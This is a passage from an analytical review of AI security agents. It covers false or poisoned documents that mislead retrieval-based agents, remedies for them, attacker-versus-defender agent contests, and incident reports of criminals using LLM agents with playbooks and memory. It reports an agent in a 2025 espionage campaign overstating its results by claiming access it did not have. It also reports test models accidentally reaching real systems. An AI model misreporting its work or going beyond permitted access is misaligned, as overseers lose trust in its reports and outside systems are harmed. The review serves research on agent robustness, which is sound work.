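One challenge also changes class between tests. Agents accepted its false claim about a database's behaviour when given the write-up directly, but in the full test an agent found code that contradicted the claim and rejected it. Park and colleagues still list the claim as runtime-dependent when they test remedies. A stronger experiment would have people classify the claims before any agent saw them, then check whether the classes predicted the results.

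All the tests used one agent design, and none of the agents tried to run the software to check a claim or looked up the software's exact version. An agent that routinely made these checks might reject many of the runtime-dependent claims. Park and colleagues acknowledge that better tools for such checks could change the results.

### Instructions and separate checks

The simplest remedy tested was to instruct the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not. In five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, acceptance of the false claims fell from 100% to zero in four and to about zero in the fifth. The agents marked the false claims as unverified and went back to plans based on the code.

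This result is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' view that an agent is "effectively forced" to treat such claims as plausible. The instruction gave the agents no new evidence, yet they stopped relying on the claims. They had apparently been treating unverified statements as facts, a mistake they could avoid without knowing whether the statements were true.

The test did not include true claims that the agent could not verify. A correct account of a new flaw may look as unsupported as a false one, so the same instruction could make an agent ignore the document it most needs. The agents in these five cases also had code to consult. Without code, the instruction can make an agent more cautious but cannot give it the right answer.

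*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a larger study, found instructions less reliable. It tested 11 model configurations from four vendors on 916 pairs of code samples. The models looked for vulnerabilities and were given true or false evidence from static analysis, which examines code without running it. Instructions did not consistently make the models defer less to the evidence, and the most promising instruction failed when the experiment was repeated. In another test, a separate step checked each claim and showed the model which claims had been refuted. This helped one of two models and did not make true evidence less useful.

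Static-analysis evidence differs from a write-up, so this study does not overturn the earlier result. But success in only five cases would give a developer little reason to rely on an instruction alone.

### Comparing and scoring sources

Park and colleagues also had the agent retrieve and compare several sources. The agent then accepted false documents much less often if the store also contained a correct one, but the comparison did not help if there was no correct document.

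Many real vulnerabilities have few or no public proof-of-concept reports to compare. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 470,921 reports from 13 platforms and matched them against 234,982 CVE entries. They found no report for 78.9% of the entries and exactly one for another 10.9%, leaving about one in ten with two or more. True coverage is probably higher, because fewer than a fifth of the reports gave a CVE number.

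Several documents may also share one origin. *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub* (Robin The, 2026) covers more than 93,000 repositories, most of them forks (copies of someone else's repository). *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) recommends that retrieval systems remove near-identical reports, require sources from several publishers, and attach a source and date to each claim.

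Another approach is to score the credibility of each source. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, did this for defenders who search reports about attackers and their methods. They adapted PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports rarely cite each other, so a language model estimates how closely a newer report continues the discussion in an older one, and the system treats the estimate as a citation with weight *w*. The basic score of document *i* is

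$$\alpha_i=\frac{1-\beta}{n}+\beta\sum_{j}\frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,\alpha_j$$

Here *n* is the number of documents, *β* is 0.85, and the first sum covers every document *j* that cites document *i*. Each document passes part of its score to the documents it cites, in proportion to the weights. A document that no other document cites gets only the first term, which is the lowest possible score. The system then reduces the scores of older documents and gives credit to authors whose earlier documents scored well.

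Jia and colleagues asked the system five questions about known hacking groups, after planting ten false passages for each question in a collection of about 300 excerpts. The system answered four correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only false passages and declined to answer because none had a high score.

They also invented a case in which an attacker publishes a blog post describing a web address as harmless before using it in an attack. Without the scores, the system called the address harmless, but with them it answered that it did not know.

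Like a false report, the first genuine report of a new attack has no citations, so it can score just as low. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often the system would suppress genuine reports. They describe the five questions as illustrative and too few for statistical conclusions.

### Checking a claim by running the system

An agent that doubts a document can sometimes test the claim on a copy of the software. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a CVE description and checks its work by running code. The agent reproduced 82.9% of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark and 54.3% in another. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found that agents handled flaws in simple software libraries well but consistently failed on services that needed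 several components and a login.

A failed test is only weak evidence that a claim is false, so an agent that gives up after one failure would wrongly dismiss many real flaws. Dang and colleagues asked eight people to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities from published reports, and they could reproduce only 42 (28%) directly. Most failures came from incomplete reports and trouble setting up the software. Combining several sources and using a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors raised the share reproduced to 78.7%.

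The system in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) tests a suspected flaw in an isolated environment when it can. Otherwise, it lists the conditions it could not resolve and draws a cautious conclusion.

Running the system also fails as a check if its replies are false. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested penetration-testing agents on a deliberately vulnerable web shop, using five models and 225 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the agent saw the shop's real replies, and in the other, a program between the agent and the shop altered some of them. The shop's flaws remained in place, and each test left at least one way to discover the truth.

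The results depended on the flaw. In a task about login tokens, agents found the key evidence in 45 of the altered runs and reported it with proper support in 44. In a task about a database flaw, the false replies led to a median of 14 extra actions, and no model reached a supported finding. System owners already use deceptive replies to delay intruders, and these would also mislead an honest tester who did not know about them.

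### False and malicious proofs of concept in public

False security documents are common outside the laboratory, especially just after a flaw is disclosed. React2Shell, one of the seven flaws about which Opus 4.6 accepted a false claim, is a critical vulnerability in React, a popular library for building websites. React's developers disclosed it and released a patch on 3 December 2025.

By early the next day, false proofs of concept were spreading, and publications and some vulnerability databases had referred to them. Davidson (2025), who discovered the flaw, warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that the false ones worked only on sites whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions. A tester who relied on one could therefore conclude that a vulnerable site was safe. A genuine proof of concept began to circulate publicly about 30 hours after disclosure.

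By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck, a company that reviews published exploits by hand, had approved 128 React2Shell exploits from GitHub and blocked 127. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) reports that the first wave was almost entirely useless AI-generated code. Careless authors can therefore fill a knowledge base with false information without intending to deceive.

Other repositories contain malicious code that attacks whoever runs it. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) examined 20,423 unique GitHub repositories with proofs of concept and estimated that 2.5% were malicious. Information Security Buzz reported an earlier figure of 10.3% from researchers at the same institute. In the newer study, automated services flagged 9.6% of the repositories, but manual checks found that many of those warnings were false alarms.

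Criminals have used such repositories to target security researchers. YesWeHack's *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), written with the security company Sekoia, identifies at least seven since November 2025, including one for React2Shell. YesWeHack builds scanners for new vulnerabilities and, like most companies that do so, uses code that others share. Its staff discovered the campaign when they checked a suggested proof of concept before running it. YesWeHack and Sekoia warn that the rush to cover a new flaw makes people skip such checks.

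Attackers are also exposed to false documents. TechRadar's *Dangerous WebRAT malware now being spread by GitHub repositories* describes 15 fake exploits found by the security company Kaspersky. The exploits' intended victims may have included other criminals.

These cases complicate the advice to test claims by running them, because an agent that downloads a proof of concept to check whether a flaw is real may run malware. The agent needs an isolated environment, but YesWeHack points out that realistic tests often involve systems connected to the internet, and that even an isolated test can leak information about a client.

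### Fresh knowledge and trusted knowledge

An agent could avoid most false documents by searching only vetted sources, but it would then miss much of the newest information. A simple calculation shows when the wider search is still worthwhile. Suppose a share *f* of the documents is false, a true document raises the agent's success rate by *g* percentage points, and a false one lowers it by *h*. On average, using a document changes success by

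$$(1-f)\,g-f\,h$$

which is positive as long as *f* is below *g*/(*g* + *h*). With *g* at 20 points, roughly the gain that Yu and colleagues measured with a closely matched knowledge base, and *h* also at 20, the agent benefits until half the documents are false. If a false document costs 60 points, the limit is a quarter. (The losses are invented, because Park and colleagues measured how often agents accepted false claims, not how much success they lost.)

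True documents are most useful just after a vulnerability is disclosed, but false ones are also most common then and least likely to have been corrected. For an older vulnerability such as Log4Shell, an agent can search only established sources and lose little useful information.

Vetting takes time and does not guarantee detail. Exploit-DB, a public archive, checks exploits before listing them, but GitHub does not. GitHub's separate database of security advisories does have a review process, and published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates from a sample that roughly half of these lacked proof that the flaw was exploitable. An agent that uses only vetted sources may find nothing that settles a disputed claim.

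When a plan depends mainly on one claim that an agent cannot verify, Park and colleagues recommend that the agent treat the plan as provisional and look for more evidence or ask a person. Waiting can be harmful when attacks have already begun, but defenders often have a safe action that does not depend on the disputed claim. Davidson, for example, advised anyone unsure whether React2Shell affected them to install the patch. An attacker still needs a working exploit, although trying several may take little effort.

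## When attacker and defender know different things: contests and arguments

How much an agent gains from a document depends partly on what its opponent knows. A write-up of a flaw is little use to an attacker once the defender has read about the flaw and patched it. Most of the tests described so far included only one side and gave it documents, so they cannot show what happens when both sides search.

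### Four cases

A direct test would set an attacking agent against a defending agent on the same system and vary which of them could search a knowledge base. The result in each case would be the share of runs that ended in a break-in, counting only runs in which the defender kept the system working.

An invented example shows why all four cases matter. Suppose a system has ten flaws. The defender leaves each one open with probability *u*, and the attacker can exploit an open flaw with probability *a*. If the flaws are independent, the chance of a break-in is

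$$b=1-(1-ua)^{10}$$

A knowledge base raises the attacker's chance of exploiting an open flaw from 20% to 40% and lowers the defender's chance of leaving a flaw open from 20% to 10%.

| Who searches | Break-in rate in the example | Nearest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 33.5% | Contests that did not vary what the agents could look up |
| Only the attacker | 56.6% | Ablations of attacking agents, on targets that no agent was defending |
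| Only the defender | 18.3% | Ablations of defending agents, mostly with no live attacker |
| Both sides | 33.5% | None |

The knowledge base raises the break-in rate by 23 points when only the attacker has it and lowers it by 15 when only the defender has it. When both have it, the rate is the same as when neither does, not 8 points higher as adding the two effects would predict. The effects may not cancel exactly with real documents, but nobody can work out the last row from separate tests of attack and defence.

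None of the tests described so far, and none of the contests below, varies retrieval for both attacker and defender. With break-in rates around 40%, an experiment that did so would need about 190 runs in each condition for a difference of 10 percentage points to reach two standard errors.

### Language models defending a simulated network

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), five agents defend a network in CybORG, a simulator in which agents choose from a short list of actions. Each defender sees only its own part of the network. The attackers follow fixed scripts, and simulated users occasionally fall for a phishing message. The defenders lose points when users cannot work, whether an attacker or a defensive action caused the disruption.

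A team running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, averaged −2,547 points. A team trained by reinforcement learning, practising in the simulator and learning from the score, averaged −493. Against one of the attack scripts, the language models did worse than no defenders at all, although Castro and colleagues think the scoring misrepresented security in that case.

Much of the gap may come from knowledge of this particular game. The trained agents had practised in it, while the language models received a description that deliberately left out the scoring rules. A library of public security documents would not have contained those rules either.

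The defenders could also send each other a one-byte message at every step to report roughly where they had seen suspicious activity and how serious it was. The language model sometimes misread these messages, for example by attributing a warning to the wrong agent. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes. The experiment had no version without messages, so it does not show how much the messages helped.

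### An attacker that reports to the defender

A company can have an agent attack the company's system and pass on what it finds. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a pharmacy management program with ten known vulnerabilities. The attacking agent reports the faulty file, the problematic code and the cause. The repairing agent uses the report to patch the program, and the attacker tries again, for up to five rounds. Both agents run on Gemini 3 Flash.

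A defence counts as successful only if the attack fails and the program still works. The defence succeeded on 80% of the vulnerabilities by the third round and 90% by the fifth. No repair disrupted the service. In a comparison system where the agents simply cooperated, the patch blocked the attack by breaking something in up to 60% of cases. Huang and colleagues credit the precise reports, which saved the repairing agent from making indiscriminate changes.

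That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the report's effect, since the two systems also organised the work differently. The score of nine successful defences is also generous, because the attacker found only seven working exploits over the five rounds, so at least two of those defences seem to involve flaws it never exploited. The test also covered only one program with ten flaws.

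The defender in this experiment benefited from the attacker's knowledge because the attacker shared its report. A criminal's agent would not do so, and the defender would have to reconstruct the attack from logs. The experiment shows what a defender could gain from knowing what the attacker knows, so it is closer to the oracle tests described earlier than to a contest between enemies.

### Live contests between matched teams

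In an attack-and-defence CTF contest, each team attacks the other's machine while protecting its own. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches between teams built on CAI, an open-source framework for security agents. Some of these researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Every team had one attacking and one defending agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.

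The two teams in a match received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes. Each team's defending agent could log in to its own machine as administrator, while its attacking agent had only the address of the other team's machine. Teams lost points if their services stopped working.

| Outcome | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
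| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found that agents patched flaws significantly more often than they broke in, but found no significant difference under the two stricter definitions of defence. They present this as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. The evidence is weak because a real advantage could easily go undetected in such a small sample. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 points in the attackers' favour.

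A more basic problem with comparing these percentages is that the defence's success rate depends on the measure, even within the same matches. Intruders got into 13 of the 46 machines, so 33 (72%) stayed safe. Only seven (15%) count as complete defences, because on the other 26 the defender had patched nothing or the service had been interrupted.

In these matches, patching did not go with fewer break-ins. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 others (24%). Patching is unlikely to have caused the break-ins. Easily found flaws get both patched and exploited, and some patches may have come after the break-in. But the number of patches is a poor guide to how well a machine was protected.

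People also redirected the agents during some matches, so the contests were not fully autonomous. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports similar 20-minute matches between CAI and four other agents, including Codex and Claude Code. CAI scored highest or nearly highest in three of the four pairings on one service. Each agent ran on a different model, so the results are weak evidence of how knowledge affected the outcome.

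### Guidance for one agent, for both, or shared

The published experiment closest to the four cases, in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), again used contests between CAI teams and varied which agents received advice. The software turns an agent's own logs into an attack graph and uses game theory to estimate the best moves for attacker and defender. A language model then writes a short digest for the agent. The digest reorganises what the agent has already seen and adds nothing from outside documents, so this is not retrieval.

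They gave this guidance to a team's attacker, its defender, or both. When both received it, they either had separate graphs or shared one graph and a record of the work so far. Opposing teams never shared a graph or record. The teams played on two very easy challenges, Cowsay and Pingpong. Matches missing from these percentages were draws.

| Team | Opponent | Won and lost, Cowsay | Won and lost, Pingpong |
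|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker guided | No guidance | 33.3% and 42.9% | 19.0% and 23.8% |
| Defender guided | No guidance | 57.1% and 28.6% | 25.0% and 15.0% |
| Both guided separately | No guidance | 52.9% and 23.5% | 13.6% and 31.8% |
| Both guided, shared graph | No guidance | 38.1% and 33.3% | 52.4% and 28.6% |
| Both guided, shared graph | Both guided separately | 55.0% and 15.0% | 42.9% and 14.3% |

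Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that guidance helps a defender considerably and an attacker hardly at all, but they ran too few matches to establish this. They report 25 matches per pairing, yet some of their percentages are not multiples of four, as 25 matches would require. The percentages fit 17 to 22 matches per pairing better. If those counts are right, teams with a guided defender won 17 matches and lost 9 over the two challenges, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time.

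The result for sharing is stronger. Teams with a shared graph beat teams with separate graphs by about 20 wins to 6. If each win were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Sharing probably helps because both teams defend the same kind of machine they attack, so when a team's attacker finds a flaw in the opponent's machine, its defender learns where to look in its own. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the shared graph from that of the shared working record.

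The design also does not fill the four-case table, because every match contains two contests and the final score combines them. When a team with a guided attacker meets an unguided team, its attacker faces an unguided defender while its own unguided defender faces an unguided attacker. A team with guidance for both agents also met no guided agents when it played an unguided team. Guided attackers faced guided defenders only in the matches of the last row, and those have no matching set in which one side lacked guidance. Separate counts of break-ins for each half of each match would come much closer to an answer.

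On a fixed target with a well-known flaw from 2014, attackers without guidance succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts and those guided by the language model's digest in 6 of 14, a gain of about 1.9 standard errors. (The lower figure in the paper's abstract, 20%, is for attackers with a simpler, rule-based digest.) In the live contests, though, teams with a guided attacker lost slightly more often than they won. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that the attackers fixated on one route and didn't notice when it had closed.

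If they are right, the same could happen with retrieval. A write-up describes a system as it was when someone attacked it. Attack ablations use static targets, so they may overstate how much a knowledge base helps against a defender who is changing the system.

### One way in and many tries

Since the experiments leave the question open, people mostly argue from the general position of attackers and defenders. The best-known argument is that an attacker needs only one way in, while the defender has to close them all. The number of ways in does matter. In the invented example, when neither side searches, cutting the number of flaws from ten to one would lower the break-in rate from 33.5% to 4%.

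Attackers start from a better position because they need only one way in, but this does not show that they would gain more than defenders from a library that both sides can read. If the library doubles the attacker's chance and halves the defender's lapses, the product *ua* is unchanged, so the effects cancel however many flaws there are.

Tolerance for failure is one such reason. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that an attacker who tries thousands of targets cheaply can fail at most of them and still make money. A document that does not fit the target wastes one of the attacker's attempts, while a similar mistake can break a defender's payroll system.

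The earlier calculation for false documents also applies to documents that do not fit the system in question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of the documents do not fit, and that either side gains 20 points from one that does. Suppose also that the attacker loses 5 points from a document that does not fit, while the defender loses 60. Using a document then gains the attacker 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15 points on average, and the defender 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 points. Equal access would therefore be worth almost four times as much to the attacker. A defender can reduce the loss by trying each change on a copy of the system first, but that takes time.

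Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need to know more about attack. An agent that can exploit its owner's systems can show which flaws an intruder would probably use. They propose confining such agents to audited test environments and passing the findings to agents built only for defence. RvB is a small example of how that might work.

Attackers can also act as soon as they learn something. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes that AI already lets adversaries cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes. Fast attacks are older than language models, however. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, self-spreading ransomware that infected between 3 and 16 million computers. Microsoft had released a patch for the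 flaw two months before WannaCry struck in May 2017. Many victims had not installed it, even though the information they needed was public.

### Technical problems and political ones

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks the main obstacle for defenders lies in their own organisations. He opens the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is difficult for technical reasons and defence for political ones.

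Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that automated tools do well with exploits because an exploit either works or fails, which gives them a clear signal. It is often unclear when a defence has succeeded. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

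If Chismon is right, attackers and defenders would not benefit equally from access to the same documents. An attacker who retrieves an exploit can try it at once. A defender who retrieves the matching advisory may find the patch's known side effects listed there, but may still have to work out which business systems the patch would interrupt and then get permission to interrupt them.

The CAI contests support the point about live systems. The share of teams counted as successful defenders fell from 54% to 24% once their services had to stay fully available, and Balassone and colleagues saw defending agents change settings unrelated to the flaw. The technical risk was considerable even though these agents didn't have to answer to a board or customers.

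The point about signals is less convincing as a general rule. A defender who can repeat an attack on a patched copy can see clearly whether the patch worked, as in RvB and the patching tests of CyberGym-E2E. Attackers do not always know whether they are succeeding. NCSC lists avoiding detection among their technical problems, and an intruder may get no sign that it has been detected. The false replies in ATOBench show that an agent can also misjudge the attack itself.

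Better tests could give defenders clearer signals, but a hospital would still be accountable if its agent switched off the booking system, in a way that a criminal group is not. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and judging other actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Retrieval is also easy to add to these low-risk uses. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, gives a more hopeful view of what AI could do for defenders and includes hardening systems among the main uses.

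Balassone and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite imbalance. They argue that language models are better at recognising familiar patterns than at inventing new ones, which suits defence. Their own evidence for this is thin, because agents had only four chances to find a database flaw. They noticed one every time and never exploited one. Even if the theory holds, documents might still help attackers more, because a write-up of an exploit would supply the part that models are worse at.

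### What changes when both sides learn more

Public documents can also make both sides more capable at once. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines this kind of change, looking at how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more. In its simple models, including one of attacks through software flaws, growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

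A stripped-down version shows how that can happen. Suppose attackers and defenders each find a share *s* of the flaws in a program, independently of each other. When defenders find a flaw, the maker releases a fix, and a share *i* of users install it. For a typical user, the share of flaws that attackers know and can still use is

$$s\,(1-is)$$

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs fixes | Usable flaws if half of users do |
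|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 49.5% |

As attackers and defenders both learn more, the share of flaws that attackers can use rises at first, because each side mostly finds flaws the other has missed. It later falls, because defenders have already fixed most of what attackers find. If half of users or fewer install the fixes, however, the share keeps rising as both sides learn more.

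A software maker can turn a vulnerability report into a fix for millions of machines, but the fix protects only those that receive it. Most other defenders who read the same report can only install that fix or work around the problem until it arrives. An attacker can reuse one exploit on every machine that remains unpatched.

Unlike separate searches, shared documents direct both sides to the same flaws, a difference the table leaves out. This is better for defenders than independent discovery if defenders can patch before attackers build an exploit, because attackers then have fewer flaws that only they know about. If attackers are quicker, as Martin reports that Chismon expects for now, the document helps them first.

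The balance also depends on factors outside the agents. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats an AI model's effect as depending on both its abilities and society's existing weaknesses and defences, so the same model could favour attackers in one setting and defenders in another. For example, the same advisory can lead to very different results at a bank that installs updates within a day and at a clinic with unsupported equipment. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, automation is often most disruptive before defenders have adapted. In the simple model, that period lasts as long as fixes appear faster than people install them.

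## What records of real attacks show

Since 2025, AI developers and security companies have published accounts of attacks in which criminals and spies used language-model agents. In several, the attackers gave the agent stored knowledge, such as a playbook, an archive of old vulnerabilities or notes on earlier targets. None of these accounts measures how much the knowledge helped. Many of the attacks relied on stolen or weak passwords, which attackers can often use without knowing about any software flaws.

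### What an incident report can establish

An incident report can show that attackers have used a technique, but not how common it is. If an AI company finds a collection of vulnerability notes in an attacker's account, at least one attacker works that way. Nobody knows how many attackers went undetected, and the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases are the most notable and novel the company had found, and the company warns that they are not typical.

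Detection also catches some kinds of attackers more often than others. Suppose 1,000 attackers use an AI service and 100 of them keep playbooks. The company detects 40% of those 100, because their repeated instructions are easy to recognise, but only 10% of the others. It catches 40 attackers with playbooks and 90 without, so playbooks appear in 31% of its cases although only 10% of attackers use them. (All these figures are invented.)

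Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that skill at orchestrating AI now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. This larger sample has the same bias, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic found through its own automated safeguards and investigations. Anthropic has since tuned its detection towards the highest-risk attackers, so a later sample may contain more of them even if attackers' behaviour hasn't changed.

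Each company also sees only part of an attack. An AI developer can read the instructions and notes that pass through its model, while the victim usually sees only the resulting traffic. The security company Irregular points out in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that attackers can divide a campaign among several AI providers, so that each sees only a fragment. Attackers can also avoid the providers by running a model themselves. One group linked to China hosted a model on hacked cloud systems, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

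Incident reports also lack a comparison group. Anthropic tries to judge "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. Even a perfect estimate would combine the effects of the model, its tools and its stored knowledge. Separating them would require an ablation, in which the attack is repeated with one component removed, and nobody can do that for a past attack.

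### Archives and vulnerability records

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 had the setup most similar to the retrieval systems in the laboratory tests. Its Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. They also had agents look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents used earlier proofs of concept and a knowledge base built up over time to suggest where flaws might be. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed in its own laboratory several unknown flaws in a major security product.

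The case shows that attackers use stored documents to search for zero-days. It is unclear whether the knowledge base led to the discoveries, because agents in tests by Wang and colleagues found zero-days without being given descriptions. The dozen or more findings were only possible flaws, and there is no published count of how many proved real.

Attackers have also experimented with a much larger public collection. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes an add-on for a coding agent that contains a condensed version of more than 85,000 vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-bounty platform gathered between 2010 and 2016. Google's analysts think such examples can steer a model towards flaws in a program's logic that it might otherwise overlook.

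That explanation fits Ji and colleagues' finding that models have often learned a technique but fail to identify where it applies. But the analysts report only that attackers tried the archive and give no results. The cases are at least about ten years old, so current models may have learned much of the material in training. Shao and colleagues also found no clear benefit from large general collections in their tests of CRAKEN.

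Other attackers worked directly from public vulnerability records. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVE entries and check proofs of concept. Google's analysts judge that managing the resulting stock of exploits would have been impractical without AI. The benefit here may come mainly from processing many documents quickly, which a test on one target at a time would not measure.

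Bug-bounty reports are also useful to both attackers and defenders. According to Anthropic, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, appeared to collect these reports while preparing attacks on particular companies. The reports in BountyBench described flaws that were still present, but companies have often fixed a flaw by the time a report becomes public. An old report may then be useful mainly for showing how the company builds its software.

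### Playbooks and notes on targets

Some attackers store instructions instead of facts about vulnerabilities. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, did much of its work through agents that followed editable instruction files. Anthropic found that people stepped in mainly to revise these files. The agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it if they had.

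In another case, a criminal group used prewritten instruction files as "operational playbooks", according to ITPro's report on Google's research. In less than six hours, the group's agents planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of credentials.

These playbooks need not contain anything the model didn't know. They may be useful mainly because an attacker can describe a procedure once and leave the agents to carry it out and correct problems as they go. An ablation that counts solved challenges would mostly miss this benefit, because it doesn't measure how much of a person's time each attack takes. The six hours also reflect the model's speed and tools, so they don't show how long the campaign would have taken without the playbook.

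Notes on a target are different because no model could have learned them in training. GTG-10007's agents kept target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the state of each intrusion, so a new session could continue where the last one had stopped. Similarly, Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a suspected Chinese attacker combined the Hexstrike framework with a memory system in an operation against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The memory system tracked the targets' exposed systems, and the agent used this record when deciding what to do next.

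Yu and colleagues tested Hexstrike-AI with templates for known vulnerabilities, so their result does not show what an agent gains from keeping notes on its target. But such notes probably matter in long intrusions, because an agent that has lost a working password must find it again.

Knowledge from one target can also help an attacker with the next. A Russian-speaking criminal actor, GTG-50020, broke into an AI vendor's test environment and stole the vendor's access keys for AI services. The actor then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic found that the actor had identified one attack path that worked and repeated it with small changes.

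The first successful attack gave the actor something like the closely matched documents that helped most in the laboratory, at least for attacking companies with similar systems. Defenders could not look up this information unless an earlier victim or an AI provider shared it. The published account gives the number of companies attacked but not how many attacks succeeded. The actor's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to gain that access failed.

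### Known weaknesses and false successes

A campaign that Amazon discovered in early 2026 shows that a large attack can require little specialised knowledge. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in 55 countries. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any vulnerabilities in the devices (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker found administration pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords.

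The attackers did not need an archive of exploits for those break-ins. The most useful document would have been a hardening guide for the devices' owners, since such guides commonly advise blocking outside access to remote administration and requiring two-factor authentication. That advice was public before the attacks, so, as with WannaCry, giving defenders more documents would not by itself have helped.

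Anthropic likewise calls the attack methods in its cases familiar, including stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing. In its view, AI has mainly changed the cost and speed of such work. But some of its cases involved new flaws. GTG-10007 found unknown flaws, and a lone French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented one in WordPress, software for running websites, against at least four sites.

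Google Threat Intelligence Group also found criminals preparing a mass attack with a zero-day exploit that it believes they developed with AI. The evidence was the style of the code, which included a made-up severity score. Attackers can therefore use AI to go beyond known weaknesses, although they often don't need to.

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These were not criminal attacks, but they show that capable models also use simple methods.

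Another limit is that agents may wrongly report success. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, using familiar open-source testing tools. Irregular notes in its analysis of the case that the agent regularly overstated its results, claiming access it did not have and treating public information as an important discovery. People had to check its findings, which slowed the campaign.

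Such errors could be worse for an agent with a memory, because a false success in its notes may mislead it in later sessions. But the model used in the 2025 campaign is now more than a year old, and attackers have adapted. By 2026, GTG-50020's workflow retested findings before recording them. The 2025 case is therefore weak evidence that false successes will keep slowing attackers down.

### Whether attacks have increased

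If agents with access to public knowledge were making attackers much more effective, the number of successful attacks might rise. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. But on 22 September, Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

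The difference is encouraging for defenders, but it has several possible explanations. AI may have helped software makers find flaws before attackers did. Many of the new patches may fix flaws of little use to intruders. Attackers who can get in with stolen passwords also have less reason to use new flaws. Patches are visible as soon as a company releases them, but victims may take months to discover an intrusion, so the count of attacks will lag behind the count of patches even if both are rising.

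More recent reports describe a change in methods but do not count attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends*, published on 30 October 2026, covers recent, highly automated intrusions in which attackers used agent frameworks. In September, by contrast, the report says the most advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group writes in the November edition of its tracker that attackers increasingly deploy multi-agent frameworks. Even if more attackers are using agents, the total number of attacks may not have risen, because agents may have replaced people in attacks that would have happened anyway.

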